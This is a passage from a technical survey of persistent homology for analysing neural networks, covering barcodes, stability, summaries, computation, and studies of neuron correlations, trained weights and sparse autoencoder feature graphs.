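| B | AB | 0 | 0 to 0.50 |
| C | BC | 0 | 0 to 0.55 |
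| D | CD | 0 | 0 to 0.60 |
| DA | ACD | 1 | 0.65 to 0.90 |
| AC | ABC | 1 | 0.90 to 0.90 |
| BD | ABD | 1 | 0.95 to 0.95 |
| BCD | ABCD | 2 | 0.95 to 0.95 |

The last three bars have length zero and drop out. The barcode therefore has four bars in H0 and one in H1.

The reduced column of ACD, which is the cycle AB + BC + CD + DA, shows why the method works. The cycle's last edge, DA, enters at 0.65, so the cycle cannot exist before then, and it becomes a boundary at 0.90. The additions continue until no combination with earlier columns could give a cycle whose last edge entered earlier.

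Some of the pairings depend on arbitrary choices. ABC and ACD enter at the same threshold, and if ACD came first in the list, ABC would fill the loop instead. The bar would still run from 0.65 to 0.90. Bauer (2019) explains in *Ripser* that these choices don't affect the bars in general, because adding simplices one at a time only refines the original filtration, and any extra bars have length zero. The labels B, C and D on the finite H0 bars are also arbitrary, because all four neurons enter at 0. Otter and colleagues point out that when two components of the same age merge, neither dies, and only the difference between them disappears.

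### What H0 measures

An edge fills an H0 hole exactly when it joins two separate components. Kruskal's algorithm (1956) uses the same test to build a minimum spanning tree, the set of edges that connects all the vertices with the smallest total weight. It goes through the edges from lightest to heaviest and keeps each one that joins two components. For the four neurons it keeps AB, BC and CD, and the finite H0 bars end at the weights of these edges, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60. If some weights are equal, there may be several minimum spanning trees, but they all have the same list of edge weights, as *TopoSteer* (2026) notes when it applies this match between bar ends and tree weights to language models.

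*Persistence landscape velocity* (2026) identifies the H0 deaths with the values at which clusters merge in single-linkage clustering, which starts with every point in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest gap between them. The clustering also records which clusters merge, which the barcode omits. For example, the H0 bars would be the same if the edges of weight 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 all met at neuron A instead of forming a chain.

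Any result based on H0 is therefore about spacing and clusters. The twelve clock points from the first section have eleven finite H0 bars, each of length 0.52. Twelve points spaced 0.52 apart along a straight line have the same H0 bars. If H0 bars grow longer during training, the points or their clusters have moved apart, and the average distance to the nearest neighbour might show this more simply.

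You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, give a reason to care about the information that H0 bars omit. They compare how two models represent the same n inputs by building a spanning tree for each and measuring the share of edges in common:

overlap = (number of edges in both trees) / (n − 1)

After correction for chance, this overlap generally rises with the capacity of the models. The agreement weakens and the trend flattens as shared edges are penalised more strictly for differing in length between the two models. Two models can thus agree on which inputs belong together while their H0 barcodes differ.

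### Comparing two barcodes

To compare barcodes, it helps to plot each bar as a point with its birth b as one coordinate and its death d as the other. In this persistence diagram, long bars lie far from the diagonal line where b = d. A matching pairs each point of one diagram with a point of the other or with the diagonal, since two diagrams may have different numbers of points. Pairing two points costs the larger of the two differences:

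cost = max(|b − b′|, |d − d′|)

Sending a point to the diagonal costs half the length of its bar, (d − b)/2.

The bottleneck distance is the largest cost in the best available matching. The Wasserstein distance adds the costs up instead:

d_B = min over matchings of (largest cost)

W_q = min over matchings of (sum of cost^q)^(1/q)

Suppose one diagram contains the four-neuron loop, (0.65, 0.90), and another contains a loop at (0.65, 0.80) and a hundred short bars of length 0.02. The loops are matched to each other at a distance of 0.10, and each short bar is matched to the diagonal at a distance of 0.01. The bottleneck distance is 0.10 with or without the short bars. The Wasserstein distance with q = 1 is 0.10 + 1.00 = 1.10, mostly from the short bars, and with q = 2 it is 0.14. Whether many small differences can outweigh a large one therefore depends on which distance is used.

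### The stability theorem

A barcode would be of little use if a small error in the data could change it completely. The stability theorem rules this out. *Time-inhomogeneous diffusion geometry and topology* (2022) gives it in a form that suits weighted graphs. Let f and g assign entry thresholds to the simplices of one complex, with no simplex entering before its faces. Then in every dimension:

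d_B(diagram of f, diagram of g) ≤ the largest value of |f(σ) − g(σ)| over all simplices σ

In a weighted clique complex, a simplex enters when its last edge does. If no dissimilarity changes by more than ε, no simplex's entry value changes by more than ε, so by the stability theorem the persistence diagram moves by at most ε in bottleneck distance. The dissimilarities need not be true distances, so the theorem also covers 1 minus the absolute correlation.

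For point clouds, which may have different numbers of points, Chazal, de Silva and Oudot (2012), in *Persistence stability for geometric complexes*, prove a version for Vietoris–Rips complexes:

d_B(diagram of X, diagram of Y) ≤ 2 d_GH(X, Y)

Here d_GH is the Gromov–Hausdorff distance, which is defined using pairings of the points of X and Y in which every point has at least one partner. Any two pairs give a distance between their points in X and a distance between their points in Y. The largest difference between these two distances is the pairing's distortion, and d_GH is half the smallest distortion that any pairing achieves. No smaller multiple of d_GH gives a valid bound for all data.

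If the theorem bounds the distance between two diagrams by ε, any bar longer than 2ε is more than ε from the diagonal, so it must be matched with a bar in the other diagram whose ends are both within ε of its own. The four-neuron loop has a bar of length 0.25, so it survives if every correlation changes by less than 0.125. Any bar that noise adds without a partner in the original diagram has length at most 2ε.

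The theorem's bound depends on the largest error, so one bad point can change the barcode a lot. For example, adding a thirteenth point at the centre of the clock ring, at distance 1 from every other point, fills the loop at 1.00 instead of 1.73. In high-dimensional data, small noise in every coordinate can also add up to a large change in every distance, which makes ε large. And because the theorem only compares two datasets, it gives no reason to think that a long bar in either of them reflects anything beyond chance.

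### Reducing a barcode to numbers

Statistical tests and machine learning methods usually need a fixed-length list of numbers for each network, but the number of bars varies between barcodes. Barcodes also lack a natural average, as *An introduction to Topological Data Analysis* (2017) explains. Suppose barcode X has bars from 1 to 5 and from 2 to 6, while barcode Y has bars from 1 to 6 and from 2 to 5. Pairing the bars by birth gives the average bars 1 to 5.5 and 2 to 5.5. Pairing them by death gives 1.5 to 5 and 1.5 to 6. The paired bars differ by the same amount either way, so there is no reason to prefer either average.

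Researchers therefore convert the barcode into a summary first. In the table, bar i has birth bᵢ, death dᵢ and length lᵢ = dᵢ − bᵢ, L is the sum of all the lengths, and the infinite bar is left out:

| Summary | Formula | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Longest bar | max lᵢ | Every other bar, and where the longest one starts |
| Total persistence | L = Σ lᵢ | How many bars there are and where they lie |
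| Persistent entropy | −Σ (lᵢ/L) log₂(lᵢ/L) | The overall scale and where the bars lie |
| Betti curve | β(t) = number of bars with bᵢ ≤ t < dᵢ | Which birth goes with which death |
| Landscape | λₖ(t) = k-th largest value of max(0, min(t − bᵢ, dᵢ − t)) | Nothing if complete; bars beneath several taller ones if cut short |
| Image | I(x, y) = Σ w(lᵢ) exp(−[(x − bᵢ)² + (y − lᵢ)²]/2s²) | Detail finer than the blur s or the pixels |

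The choice of summary affects which barcodes can be distinguished. Suppose barcode X has bars [1, 5) and [2, 6), and barcode Y has bars [1, 6) and [2, 5). Both have a total persistence of 8, and their Betti curves are identical because they have the same births and deaths. The longest bar has length 4 in X and 5 in Y. The entropy is 1 bit for X, whose bars have equal lengths, and 0.95 bits for Y. A classifier that receives only Betti curves cannot distinguish the two barcodes.

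Persistent entropy measures how evenly the total length is spread over the bars. The three finite H0 bars of the four neurons have an entropy of 1.581, just below the three-bar maximum of 1.585. The single H1 bar has an entropy of 0, whatever its length. Entropy is therefore a poor measure of whether a network has a strong loop, although it can help to tell one dominant bar from many similar ones.

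Betti curves are the simplest summary to plot, and *A Systematic Framework for Evaluating Topological Representations in Single-Cell Classification* (2026) turns them into a vector by recording the number of bars at fixed thresholds. The area under the curve equals the total persistence. But *A Survey of Vectorization Methods in Topological Data Analysis* (2022) describes Betti curves as unstable. A thousand very short bars at the same threshold barely affect the bottleneck distance, yet they raise the curve there by a thousand. A slight shift in a bar can also move it across one of the fixed thresholds and change the count. *Nested Ensemble Learning with Topological Data Analysis for Graph Classification and Regression* (2026) reduces this effect by averaging the curve over the interval between neighbouring thresholds.

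A landscape replaces each bar with a tent that rises from zero at the bar's birth, peaks at its midpoint with a height of half the bar's length, and falls back to zero at its death. The four-neuron loop becomes a tent with its peak at 0.775 and a height of 0.125. The function λ₁ gives the height of the highest tent at each threshold, λ₂ the second highest, and so on. Very short bars make very low tents, so landscapes do not jump as Betti curves do. According to *A Primer on Topological Data Analysis to Support Image Analysis Tasks* (2022), the full set of functions determines the barcode. The paper keeps only the top few functions, which loses some information about short bars. Landscapes can be averaged point by point, but the average may not be the landscape of any barcode.

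A persistence image is a heat map of the persistence diagram. *Scalar Field Comparison with Topological Descriptors* (2021) describes it as a weighted sum of Gaussian bumps, one for each bar, centred at the bar's birth and length. The researcher chooses the weight w, the bumps' width s and the pixel size. The weight usually increases with the bar's length. This assumes that long bars matter more, which is doubtful for networks.

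### The cost of the calculation

A thousand vertices have 499,500 possible edges, 166,167,000 triangles and more than 41 billion tetrahedra. In the worst case, the time for the standard algorithm grows with the cube of the number of simplices. For the edges and triangles needed to find loops, that would mean more than 10²⁴ steps. Actual data rarely require anywhere near that many. *Minimal Cycle Representatives in Persistent Homology using Linear Programming* (Li, Thompson and colleagues, 2021) reports that the time almost always grows in proportion to the size of the matrix. But storing so many columns takes a lot of memory, and most studies stop at H1.

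Ripser, Bauer's program for Vietoris–Rips barcodes, avoids most of this work. It uses several shortcuts:

- **Clearing.** If a triangle fills the loop that an edge created, the edge's own column must reduce to zero. In the four-neuron example, the triangles already pair with DA, AC and BD, so there is no need to reduce those three columns.
- **Cohomology.** Ripser works with the transposed matrix, in which the column of a simplex lists the larger simplices that contain it. The barcode is the same, but finding loops now takes a column for each edge instead of each triangle.
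- **Recomputing columns.** Ripser generates a column from the distances when it needs one and then discards it. This saves memory and turns out to be faster than storing the matrix.
- **Apparent pairs.** If an edge is the last face of a triangle to enter, and the triangle is the first to contain that edge, the two form a pair without any column additions. AC and ABC are an example.

Bauer illustrates the savings with 192 random points on a sphere. Computing all holes up to and including cavities requires 56,050,096 columns with the standard method. Clearing alone reduces this to 54,888,816, and clearing with cohomology reduces it to 1,161,472. For loops among a thousand vertices, the same formula gives a drop from 166,666,500 columns to 499,501.

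Most of the remaining columns need little work. On the sphere dataset, only 53 of the 18,145 pairs of edges and triangles give bars of non-zero length. One dimension up, only one of the 1,143,135 pairs does, and its bar represents the hollow of the sphere. Bauer proves that when all distances differ, the zero-length pairs in H1 are exactly the apparent ones, so only loops with bars of non-zero length require column additions. Ripser took 0.66 seconds and used 116 megabytes of memory on this dataset, while four other programs took between 11.7 and 596 seconds.

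Ripser also stops early, once one vertex has an edge to every other vertex. That vertex then forms a filled simplex with every simplex in the complex, so no hole can remain. For the four neurons, this happens at 0.90, when A has edges to B, C and D, and Ripser never has to add the edge BD.

With these savings, loops among a few thousand vertices are easy to compute. Bauer's program found the loops in a set of 2,000 points in 2.4 seconds on a desktop computer. But activation datasets are often much larger. Twenty thousand inputs give about 200 million edges and 1.3 trillion triangles, so researchers usually lower the maximum threshold or work with a subsample.

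### What a subsample can guarantee

One approach is to choose landmarks that cover the data. If every point lies within r of some landmark, the Gromov–Hausdorff distance between the landmarks and the full set is at most r. *Sliding Window Persistence of Quasiperiodic Functions* (2021) gives this inequality and the stability theorem, which together bound the bottleneck distance between the two barcodes by 2r. A common way to keep r small is to choose each new landmark as far as possible from the existing ones.

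Taking every other point of the clock ring leaves six points, and each omitted point is within 0.52 of one of them. The loop now runs from 1.00 to 1.73 instead of from 0.52 to 1.73, so its birth has moved by 0.48, well within the bound of 1.04. The theorem would guarantee the loop's survival only if the original bar were longer than 2.07, but its length is 1.21. This condition is conservative, and many loops survive without meeting it.

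The argument also requires a true distance. Because 1 minus the absolute correlation is not a true distance, the guarantee does not apply directly to a subsample of neurons. But the square root of this quantity is a true distance, and using it changes only the thresholds, so a researcher can use it to choose the landmarks and apply the bound.

Another approach, developed in *Subsampling Methods for Persistent Homology* (2014), is to draw many random subsamples of m points, compute a landscape for each, and average the landscapes. Many small calculations take far less computation than one large one, and a single outlier appears in only some of the samples. The average is an unbiased estimate of the expected landscape of m random points. It differs from the landscape of the full dataset because sparser points join later and small loops may disappear. Averages for two networks are comparable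 only if m is the same for both.

### Which vertices form the loop

A bar gives the thresholds at which a loop appears and vanishes. Researchers also want to know which neurons or inputs the loop runs through so they can interpret it, but the barcode does not determine this. The reduction produces a cycle for each bar, such as AB + BC + CD + DA for the four neurons. Li and colleagues call this a cycle representative and stress that it is usually one of many.

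If we add a fifth neuron, F, whose correlation is 0.70 with A and B and 0.05 with C and D, the edges AF and BF enter at 0.30, and the triangle ABF enters with the edge AB at 0.50. The H1 bar still runs from 0.65 to 0.90, but two cycles now represent it. One passes through A, B, C and D, and the other also passes through F, between A and B. Their sum is the boundary of the triangle ABF, so they count as the same loop in homology, and the barcode can't show whether F belongs to it.

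A representative can even include parts of another loop. Suppose one loop lasts from 0.50 to 0.70 and another, elsewhere in the network, from 0.65 to 0.90. The sum of their cycles also appears at 0.65 and becomes a boundary at 0.90, so it is a valid representative of the later bar, although half of its neurons belong to the earlier loop. Li and colleagues note that the barcode is the same for every valid choice of representatives, so it can't be used to choose between them.

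The usual remedy is to look for the smallest representative, but "smallest" can mean the fewest edges, the shortest total length or the smallest enclosed area. Finding the shortest cycle for a bar is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Li and colleagues use linear programming to minimise the sum of the absolute coefficients of the edges. Their method shortened the cycles, but on most datasets it took longer than computing the original cycles.

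The smallest cycle may not be unique either. When the threshold for the clock points reaches 1.00, each hour has an edge to the hours one and two steps away. The shortest cycle around the clock then has six edges and passes through either the even hours or the odd ones. A researcher who labelled the loop by the vertices of a shortest cycle would list only six of the twelve hours, and which six would depend on the software.

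If all the edge weights differ, every representative of a bar contains the edge that enters at the bar's birth, because without that edge the cycle would have existed earlier. In the four-neuron example, this edge is DA, the weakest link in the square. Neurons other than D and A may vary between representatives, so researchers who suppress "the neurons in the loop" should check whether their result holds for several representatives.

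## Complexes whose vertices are neurons or learned features

Researchers used clique complexes of neurons in neuroscience before applying them to artificial networks. A recording from an animal's brain, like the activations of a network's layer, forms a table with one column per neuron, and in both cases the correlations between columns give the edge weights. The brain study by Giusti and colleagues is a useful standard for later work because it compares the holes in its recordings with those in several kinds of artificial data. Most later studies of artificial networks used fewer controls.

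### Place cells in the rat hippocampus

A place cell is a neuron that fires mostly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. Cells with neighbouring fields tend to fire at about the same time, so their correlations should reflect the layout of the fields. Giusti and colleagues asked whether clique complexes could detect this layout from the correlations, without data on the rat's position.

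They used 18 recordings of 60 to 88 cells each. In nine of them, rats explored a square box 1.5 metres across. In five the rats ran in a wheel, and in four they were in REM sleep. The weight for a pair of cells measures how often one fires within a second after the other, divided by the rate expected if the two were independent. The researchers added edges from the strongest weight to the weakest, and plotted the numbers of loops, cavities and three-dimensional holes (β₁, β₂ and β₃) against the edge density ρ. They then took the area under each curve:

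β̄ₘ = ∫ βₘ(ρ) dρ

This is the total persistence, with the length of each bar measured in edge density.

Random weights give large areas under the Betti curves. If the edges AB and BC are already present, the edge AC is no more likely than any other to come next, so holes stay open for a long time. With distances, if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C, so AC soon follows and cliques fill the holes. The peaks of the curves also rise from β₁ to β₃ for random weights, but fall for random points in a cube.

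For their main example, a recording of 88 cells during exploration, Giusti and colleagues made five kinds of comparison data:

| Comparison | Construction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | The same correlations, assigned to pairs at random | Betti curves about ten times higher than the recording's |
| Row sums kept | Random weights that preserve each cell's expected total correlation | Much like the shuffled data |
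| Random points | 88 points in a cube of 5 to 88 dimensions, with closer pairs ranked higher | Areas match the recording's |
| Simulated place cells | Spikes generated from each cell's place field and the rat's actual path | Areas match those of random points |
| Scrambled place fields | The same simulation after cutting each field into 10,000 squares and rearranging them | β̄₂ and β̄₃ too large for random points, β̄₁ not |

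The row-sum control rules out the possibility that the areas are small only because some cells follow the activity of the whole population more closely than others. The scrambled fields test whether the result could arise just because all the cells respond to one shared signal, the rat's position. The shared signal lowers the areas well below those of shuffled data, but the higher-dimensional areas remain above those of random points, so the arrangement of the fields matters.

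Loops alone could not have settled this, because β̄₁ was compatible with geometry for both real and scrambled fields. Most work on artificial networks computes no homology beyond loops, so it may miss similar differences.

Eight of the nine exploration recordings were consistent with random points, as were all five wheel-running recordings and three of the four REM sleep recordings. Because the rat was not moving through space during wheel running or REM sleep, Giusti and colleagues inferred that the wiring of the hippocampus shapes the geometric structure, and that the structure is not merely a by-product of the rat's changing position.

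The evidence for this inference is weaker than that from exploration. The test rejects geometry only when an area is too large for random points in as many dimensions as there are cells, so a recording can pass without having anything like a two-dimensional map. The sleep recordings lasted 30 seconds to 4 minutes, compared with 16 to 63 minutes for exploration. At timescales much finer than one second, the geometric pattern deteriorated during sleep and wheel running but not during exploration. Other signals could also organise the cells. For example, time spent in the wheel could order them along a line much as position does. Low-rank matrices are another possible explanation for small Betti numbers.

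### Edges from trained weights

An artificial network has an advantage over a brain here, because every connection strength is known exactly. Watanabe and Yamana (2021), in *Topological Measurement of Deep Neural Networks Using Persistent Homology*, built their complexes from these weights without running any inputs through the network. They define the relevance of neuron i to neuron j in the next layer as its share of the positive weights that j receives:

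Rᵢⱼ = w⁺ᵢⱼ / Σₖ w⁺ₖⱼ

Here w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. For neurons further apart, the relevance is the largest product of relevances along any path between them. A group of neurons becomes a simplex when every pair in it has a relevance of at least t, and t falls from 1 to 10⁻⁷ in 64 steps.

Suppose neuron a feeds b and c, which both feed d, with relevances of 0.4 for ab, 0.3 for ac, and 0.5 for bd and cd. At t = 0.3 the four edges form a square. The best path from a to d has relevance 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so at t = 0.2 the edge ad enters and divides the square into two filled triangles. A single chain of neurons cannot produce a loop, because the edge between its ends completes a filled simplex. Watanabe and Yamana interpret loops as combinations of features and assume that more loops mean more complex knowledge.

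They tested the method on networks that classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). For the photographs, they analysed only the fully connected layers at the end. They trained each network on between one and ten of the classes, but it always had ten output neurons, so some outputs often went unused. They repeated each case ten times with different starting weights. The table gives the average number of short H1 bars, those that last at most five steps. The column headings include the sizes of the two hidden layers.

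| Classes used in training | MNIST, 300 and 100 | CIFAR-10, 300 and 100 | CIFAR-10, 512 and 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 96 | 11 | 115 |
| 7 | 209 | 78 | 375 |
| 5 | 332 | 142 | 380 |
| 3 | 131 | 158 | 764 |
| 2 | 0 | 36 | 581 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Short bars seem to accompany unused outputs. A network with five outputs trained on five digits had no short bars, while one with twenty outputs trained on ten digits had some. But short bars also disappear when there is only one class and nine outputs are unused, which Watanabe and Yamana attribute to the simplicity of the task. The absence of short bars therefore doesn't show that every output is used. Checking whether an output neuron stays near zero on every input is an easier way to find unused ones, since training pushes their outputs towards zero.

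The total number of bars is even less informative. The larger CIFAR-10 network had about nine times as many bars as the smaller one, but it also had 8.6 times as many weights, by Watanabe and Yamana's estimate. They take the extra bars as a sign that the larger network can learn more, but the count may simply reflect the network's size.

### Edges from correlated activations

Ballester and colleagues used activations instead, with 1 minus the absolute correlation as the dissimilarity. They tested their predictions of the generalization gap on two collections of networks from the public contest on this problem, one with 96 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and the other with 54 trained on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. For each network they computed H0 and H1 barcodes and reduced them to a few numbers. They then fitted a linear regression on half of the networks and used it to predict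 the gap in the other half.

The table gives R² scores on networks left out of the fitting. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a score of 0 means the predictions are no better than always guessing the average gap.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Barcode summaries | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Interpex (how consistently classes group in the representations) | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| Always Generalize (robustness to altered images) | 0.97 | 0.89 |
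| BrAIn (a graph built from the representations) | 0.45 | 0.72 |

The last three methods came from the contest winners. The barcodes ranked second on both collections and did not fail on CIFAR-10 as Interpex did. Summaries that emphasise long bars, such as the ten longest lengths, predicted less well than the averages and spreads of births and deaths. Ballester and colleagues conclude that short bars, which many studies treat as noise, carry information about the gap.

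They attribute the result to the variety of features that neurons learn. A late H0 death means that two groups of neurons are only weakly correlated with each other, and a late H1 death means that neurons on opposite sides of a loop differ. Both suggest that the network has learned many distinct features, which could help it on new data. Among networks of the same depth, those whose deaths were later on average and less spread out tended to have smaller gaps.

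Depth may also explain some of the barcode's success in predicting the gap, because depth strongly influences the gap and plots of the average death separate the networks neatly into clusters by depth. A regression on depth and average correlation would show how much the holes add to the prediction.

Songdechakraiwut and Wu (2025), in *Functional Connectomes of Neural Networks*, criticise graphs like those of Watanabe and Yamana for using a network's structure without any data from the task it performs. They call the table of absolute correlations between hidden neurons a functional connectome. They compare the network's weights to the nerve fibres of a brain, and the correlations to the joint activity that a functional scan measures.

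Their own method keeps connected components and loops but never fills in triangles, so it does not build a clique complex. Each edge outside the maximum spanning tree counts as one loop, which lasts until that edge is removed. For the four neurons of the earlier example, the barcode reduces to two sorted lists: 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40 for the tree edges, and 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05 for the other edges. The method compares two networks by comparing their lists entry by entry, which takes about a second for graphs with thousands of neurons.

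To test the method, they trained 20 networks on each dataset with each of four training procedures: batch normalisation, dropout, an L2 penalty on the weights, and none of these. They then clustered each dataset's 80 connectomes without using the procedure labels. Purity is the share of networks trained with the most common procedure in their cluster.

| Dataset | Components and unfilled loops | Vietoris–Rips loops (best of five methods) | Correlations compared pair by pair |
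|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.51 |

The training procedure clearly affects the correlations, but it is less clear that the effect is topological. The pair-by-pair comparison in the last column was bound to do badly because it matches neuron 5 in one network with neuron 5 in another, and neurons in separately trained networks don't correspond by index. Sorting the correlations removes this problem, and the unfilled-loop method does little more than sort them. Filling the triangles improved the clusters on two datasets and worsened them on the third.

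Songdechakraiwut and Wu also built a separate connectome for each class of image and tried to recover the ten classes. Their method reached purities between 0.46 and 0.57, against 0.1 by chance. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the best methods based on Vietoris–Rips loops did better, at 0.59 to 0.64. But Ballester and colleagues found that barcodes from a single class mostly resembled those from all the classes together. Their networks varied in depth, which may have made differences between classes look small.

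### What each graph leaves out

Complexes built from a network's weights can differ sharply from those built from its activations. Two neurons in one layer with identical incoming weights and biases have a correlation of 1, so an edge joins them at the start of a correlation filtration. In Watanabe and Yamana's graph they never share an edge, because no path leads from one neuron to another in the same layer. A neuron can also have large weights but a bias so negative that it never becomes active. It has strong connections in the weight graph, but Ballester and colleagues discard it because its activation never varies.

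The weight graph also leaves out negative weights, which much of a network's computation depends on. It can change even when the network's function does not. In the many networks that use the activation function φ(z) = max(0, z), doubling a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights does not affect the output. Suppose a neuron in the next layer receives a weight of 1 from this neuron and 1 from another. The rescaling changes their relevances from ½ and ½ to ⅓ and ⅔, but it does not change the correlations between neurons' activations.

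The edges of a correlation graph have no direction and do not distinguish influence from a shared cause. Two neurons may rise and fall together because one drives the other, or because both respond to the brightness of the image. The graph also depends on the inputs used to compute it. If two neurons respond to different breeds of dog, their activations may have a strong positive correlation on a mixture of dogs and vehicles but a negative correlation on dogs alone.

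Both kinds of graph can also leave out neurons. Large networks have too many for an H1 calculation, so Ballester and colleagues sample 3,000 at a time, sometimes less than 1% of the total, and combine the results of 20 samples. Without neuron B, for example, the four-neuron square from earlier has only three vertices, so its loop disappears from the barcode, and the average finite H0 death rises from 0.55 to 0.625. Leaving out a well-connected neuron, like E in the earlier example, can instead open a loop. A sample of 3,000 is also a larger share of a small network than of a big one, so average deaths may partly reflect network size.

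The sampling rule also matters. Ballester and colleagues favour "top" neurons, those with the largest activation in the whole network on at least one of 2,000 training images. A neuron that is top on just one image has as much weight in the sampling as all the non-top neurons together. Practically every top neuron therefore appears in all 20 samples, and only the other neurons vary. Since there can be at most 2,000 top neurons, the others fill at least 1,000 places in each sample. Combining the samples reduces the random variation from choosing these less active neurons, but it doesn't show what a different sampling rule would have found. Layers with large activations also contribute more top neurons, even though correlation ignores scale.

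### Graphs of sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoder features avoid some of these problems, since each tends to have a clearer meaning than a neuron. But researchers still have to decide what an edge between two features means:

- **Decoder similarity** compares the directions that the two features add to the activation vector, usually by the cosine of the angle between them. It requires no inputs.
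- **Co-activation** measures how often the two features are active together on a body of text.
- **Conditional dependence** joins two features only if one helps to predict the other when the remaining features are already known.

Suppose A and B each equal C plus independent noise with the same variance as C. A and B then have a correlation of 0.5, so a co-activation graph can contain the whole triangle ABC. But once C is known, A doesn't help predict B, so the conditional graph contains only the path A–C–B. Because the conditional graph omits edges that would complete triangles, its clique complex can have loops that would be filled in the clique complex of a correlation graph.

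In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) compared decoder similarity with co-activation. They ran 50,000 documents through Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B and recorded which of about 16,000 features were active in each block of 256 tokens. Their best measure of co-activation was the phi coefficient, the correlation between two columns of zeros and ones. Clustering the features by this measure gave one group active mainly on code and mathematics and another active on English prose.

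Features in the same group also tended to have similar decoder directions. The agreement between the two ways of clustering was 954 standard deviations above the mean for randomly permuted labels. This leaves no doubt that the two graphs are related, though they are not interchangeable. With thousands of features, even a modest relationship can produce a figure this large.

Graphs can also be used to browse features. The usual alternative is a two-dimensional plot, but Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* that such plots can have compression artefacts and misleading neighbourhoods. *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses Mapper, which divides the data into overlapping groups, makes each group a vertex, and draws an edge between two groups that share members. The result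 is the graph part of a nerve, where each vertex is a group of features rather than a single feature.

The Mapper study applied this to features of GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. It measured the similarity between features by the correlation of their activity across a body of text. One stretch of the graph runs from features for phrases such as "attributed to" and "associated with", through verbs such as "connect" and "belong", to phrases such as "in conjunction with". The study interprets this as a progression towards more explicit relationships. A later graph, built from decoder directions, grouped together many features that respond to the previous token. Most of these features had misleading automatically generated descriptions.

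These are useful leads for someone exploring a large set of features, but they are weak evidence of structure, because people chose the regions and interpreted them afterwards, and the study reports no comparison with shuffled data. Mapper's graph also depends on the choice of overlapping groups. Although Mapper is part of topological data analysis, it doesn't produce a barcode.

Conditional dependence graphs have had stricter statistical tests. *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) builds them for features of Google's Gemma models, using general web text and texts related to biological hazards. It predicts each feature from a shortlist of others by LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, and draws edges for the nonzero coefficients. It uses randomised data to remove edges that chance could produce. The resulting graphs are sparse,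 stable when the data are resampled, and divided into modules of related features. Neither decoder similarity nor raw correlation explains them well. The two sets of texts share only some of the structure.

A forum post, *preliminary results on building graphs from saes*, gives detailed numbers for the same kind of method on Gemma 2 27B with about 131,000 features. Its author ran the procedure on 30 random samples of text and, for each sample, on a copy of the data with each feature's activations shuffled separately.

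| Edge appears in at least | Edges found | Edges expected from shuffled data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 sample | 204,609 | 196,273 |
| 2 samples | 57,047 | 1,981 |
| 5 samples | 15,165 | 1 |
| 30 samples | 302 | 0 |

A graph built from one sample would be almost entirely noise, but requiring each edge to appear twice lowers the estimated share of false edges to about 3.5%. The 302 most stable edges connect 227 features. Some of these features form small, coherent groups, such as one for possessive pronouns and another for forms of "to be".

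Shuffling each feature separately destroys every relationship between features, including ordinary correlation. The comparison therefore rules out chance but cannot show that conditional dependence adds anything to correlation. The author similarly describes the graph as a refinement of the correlations used to pick the shortlist.

### Ablating groups of co-active features

None of these graphs shows whether the language model uses the groups. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (published at ACL 2026) by changing the features while Gemma 2 2B was running. Their questions combined a concept with a relation, such as China and "capital city".

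For each prompt, the researchers take the five most active features at every token in every layer. They join two features in neighbouring layers if their activations correlate above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens. They then remove features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in general text, and split what remains into connected components. Usually only two or three components have much effect on the model's answer when ablated, and the researchers choose among these by hand to represent each concept and relation.

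The main test combines ablation with steering. Given a question about the capital of China, they set the features in the China component to zero and amplify those in the Nigeria component. The answer changes from Beijing to Abuja. Replacing the relation instead can change the answer from Beijing to Chinese. The test questions had a different wording from the prompts used to find the components. The table shows how often the model gave the intended new answer:

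| Component replaced | Country facts | Word translation | Verb changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

Deng and colleagues never managed to switch only the relation in the verb tasks for synonyms, antonyms and past tenses. They suggest that no single component promotes the right words here, because so many different words can be correct.

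Ablating the country-fact components had fairly specific effects, leaving accuracy at 100% on the verb tasks and 93% on translation. Ablating the verb components had less specific effects, reducing accuracy on the other two tasks to 73% and 64%.

This is much stronger evidence of function than a coherent-looking cluster, but it is evidence about groups of features and weaker evidence about the edges between them. A prompt has few tokens, and two features that are active only on the same single token have a correlation of exactly 1. The China component may therefore consist largely of features that respond to the word "China", whether or not they influence one another.

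Deng and colleagues did find that changing a whole component works better than changing only its most influential feature. In country questions, changing the whole component switched the concept 96% of the time, compared with 83% for the single feature. But a component also has more features to change, so a fairer control would change the same number of influential features chosen without the graph.

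### Persistent homology of feature graphs

No published study appears to have computed persistent homology on clique complexes of sparse autoencoder feature graphs. Studies so far have used clusters, connected components, Mapper graphs and stable edges. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) describes the higher-order structure of co-occurrence across features as "largely unexamined". The paper builds a separate graph for each feature, with tokens as vertices, and compares these graphs without computing holes.

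Existing studies show that features form groups beyond what chance would produce, that the groups depend on how an edge is defined, and that changing some groups changes the model's answers. This work comes closest to homology when it computes connected components at one threshold, since H0 tracks how those components merge as the threshold changes. It is unknown whether features form loops that survive comparison with a null model.

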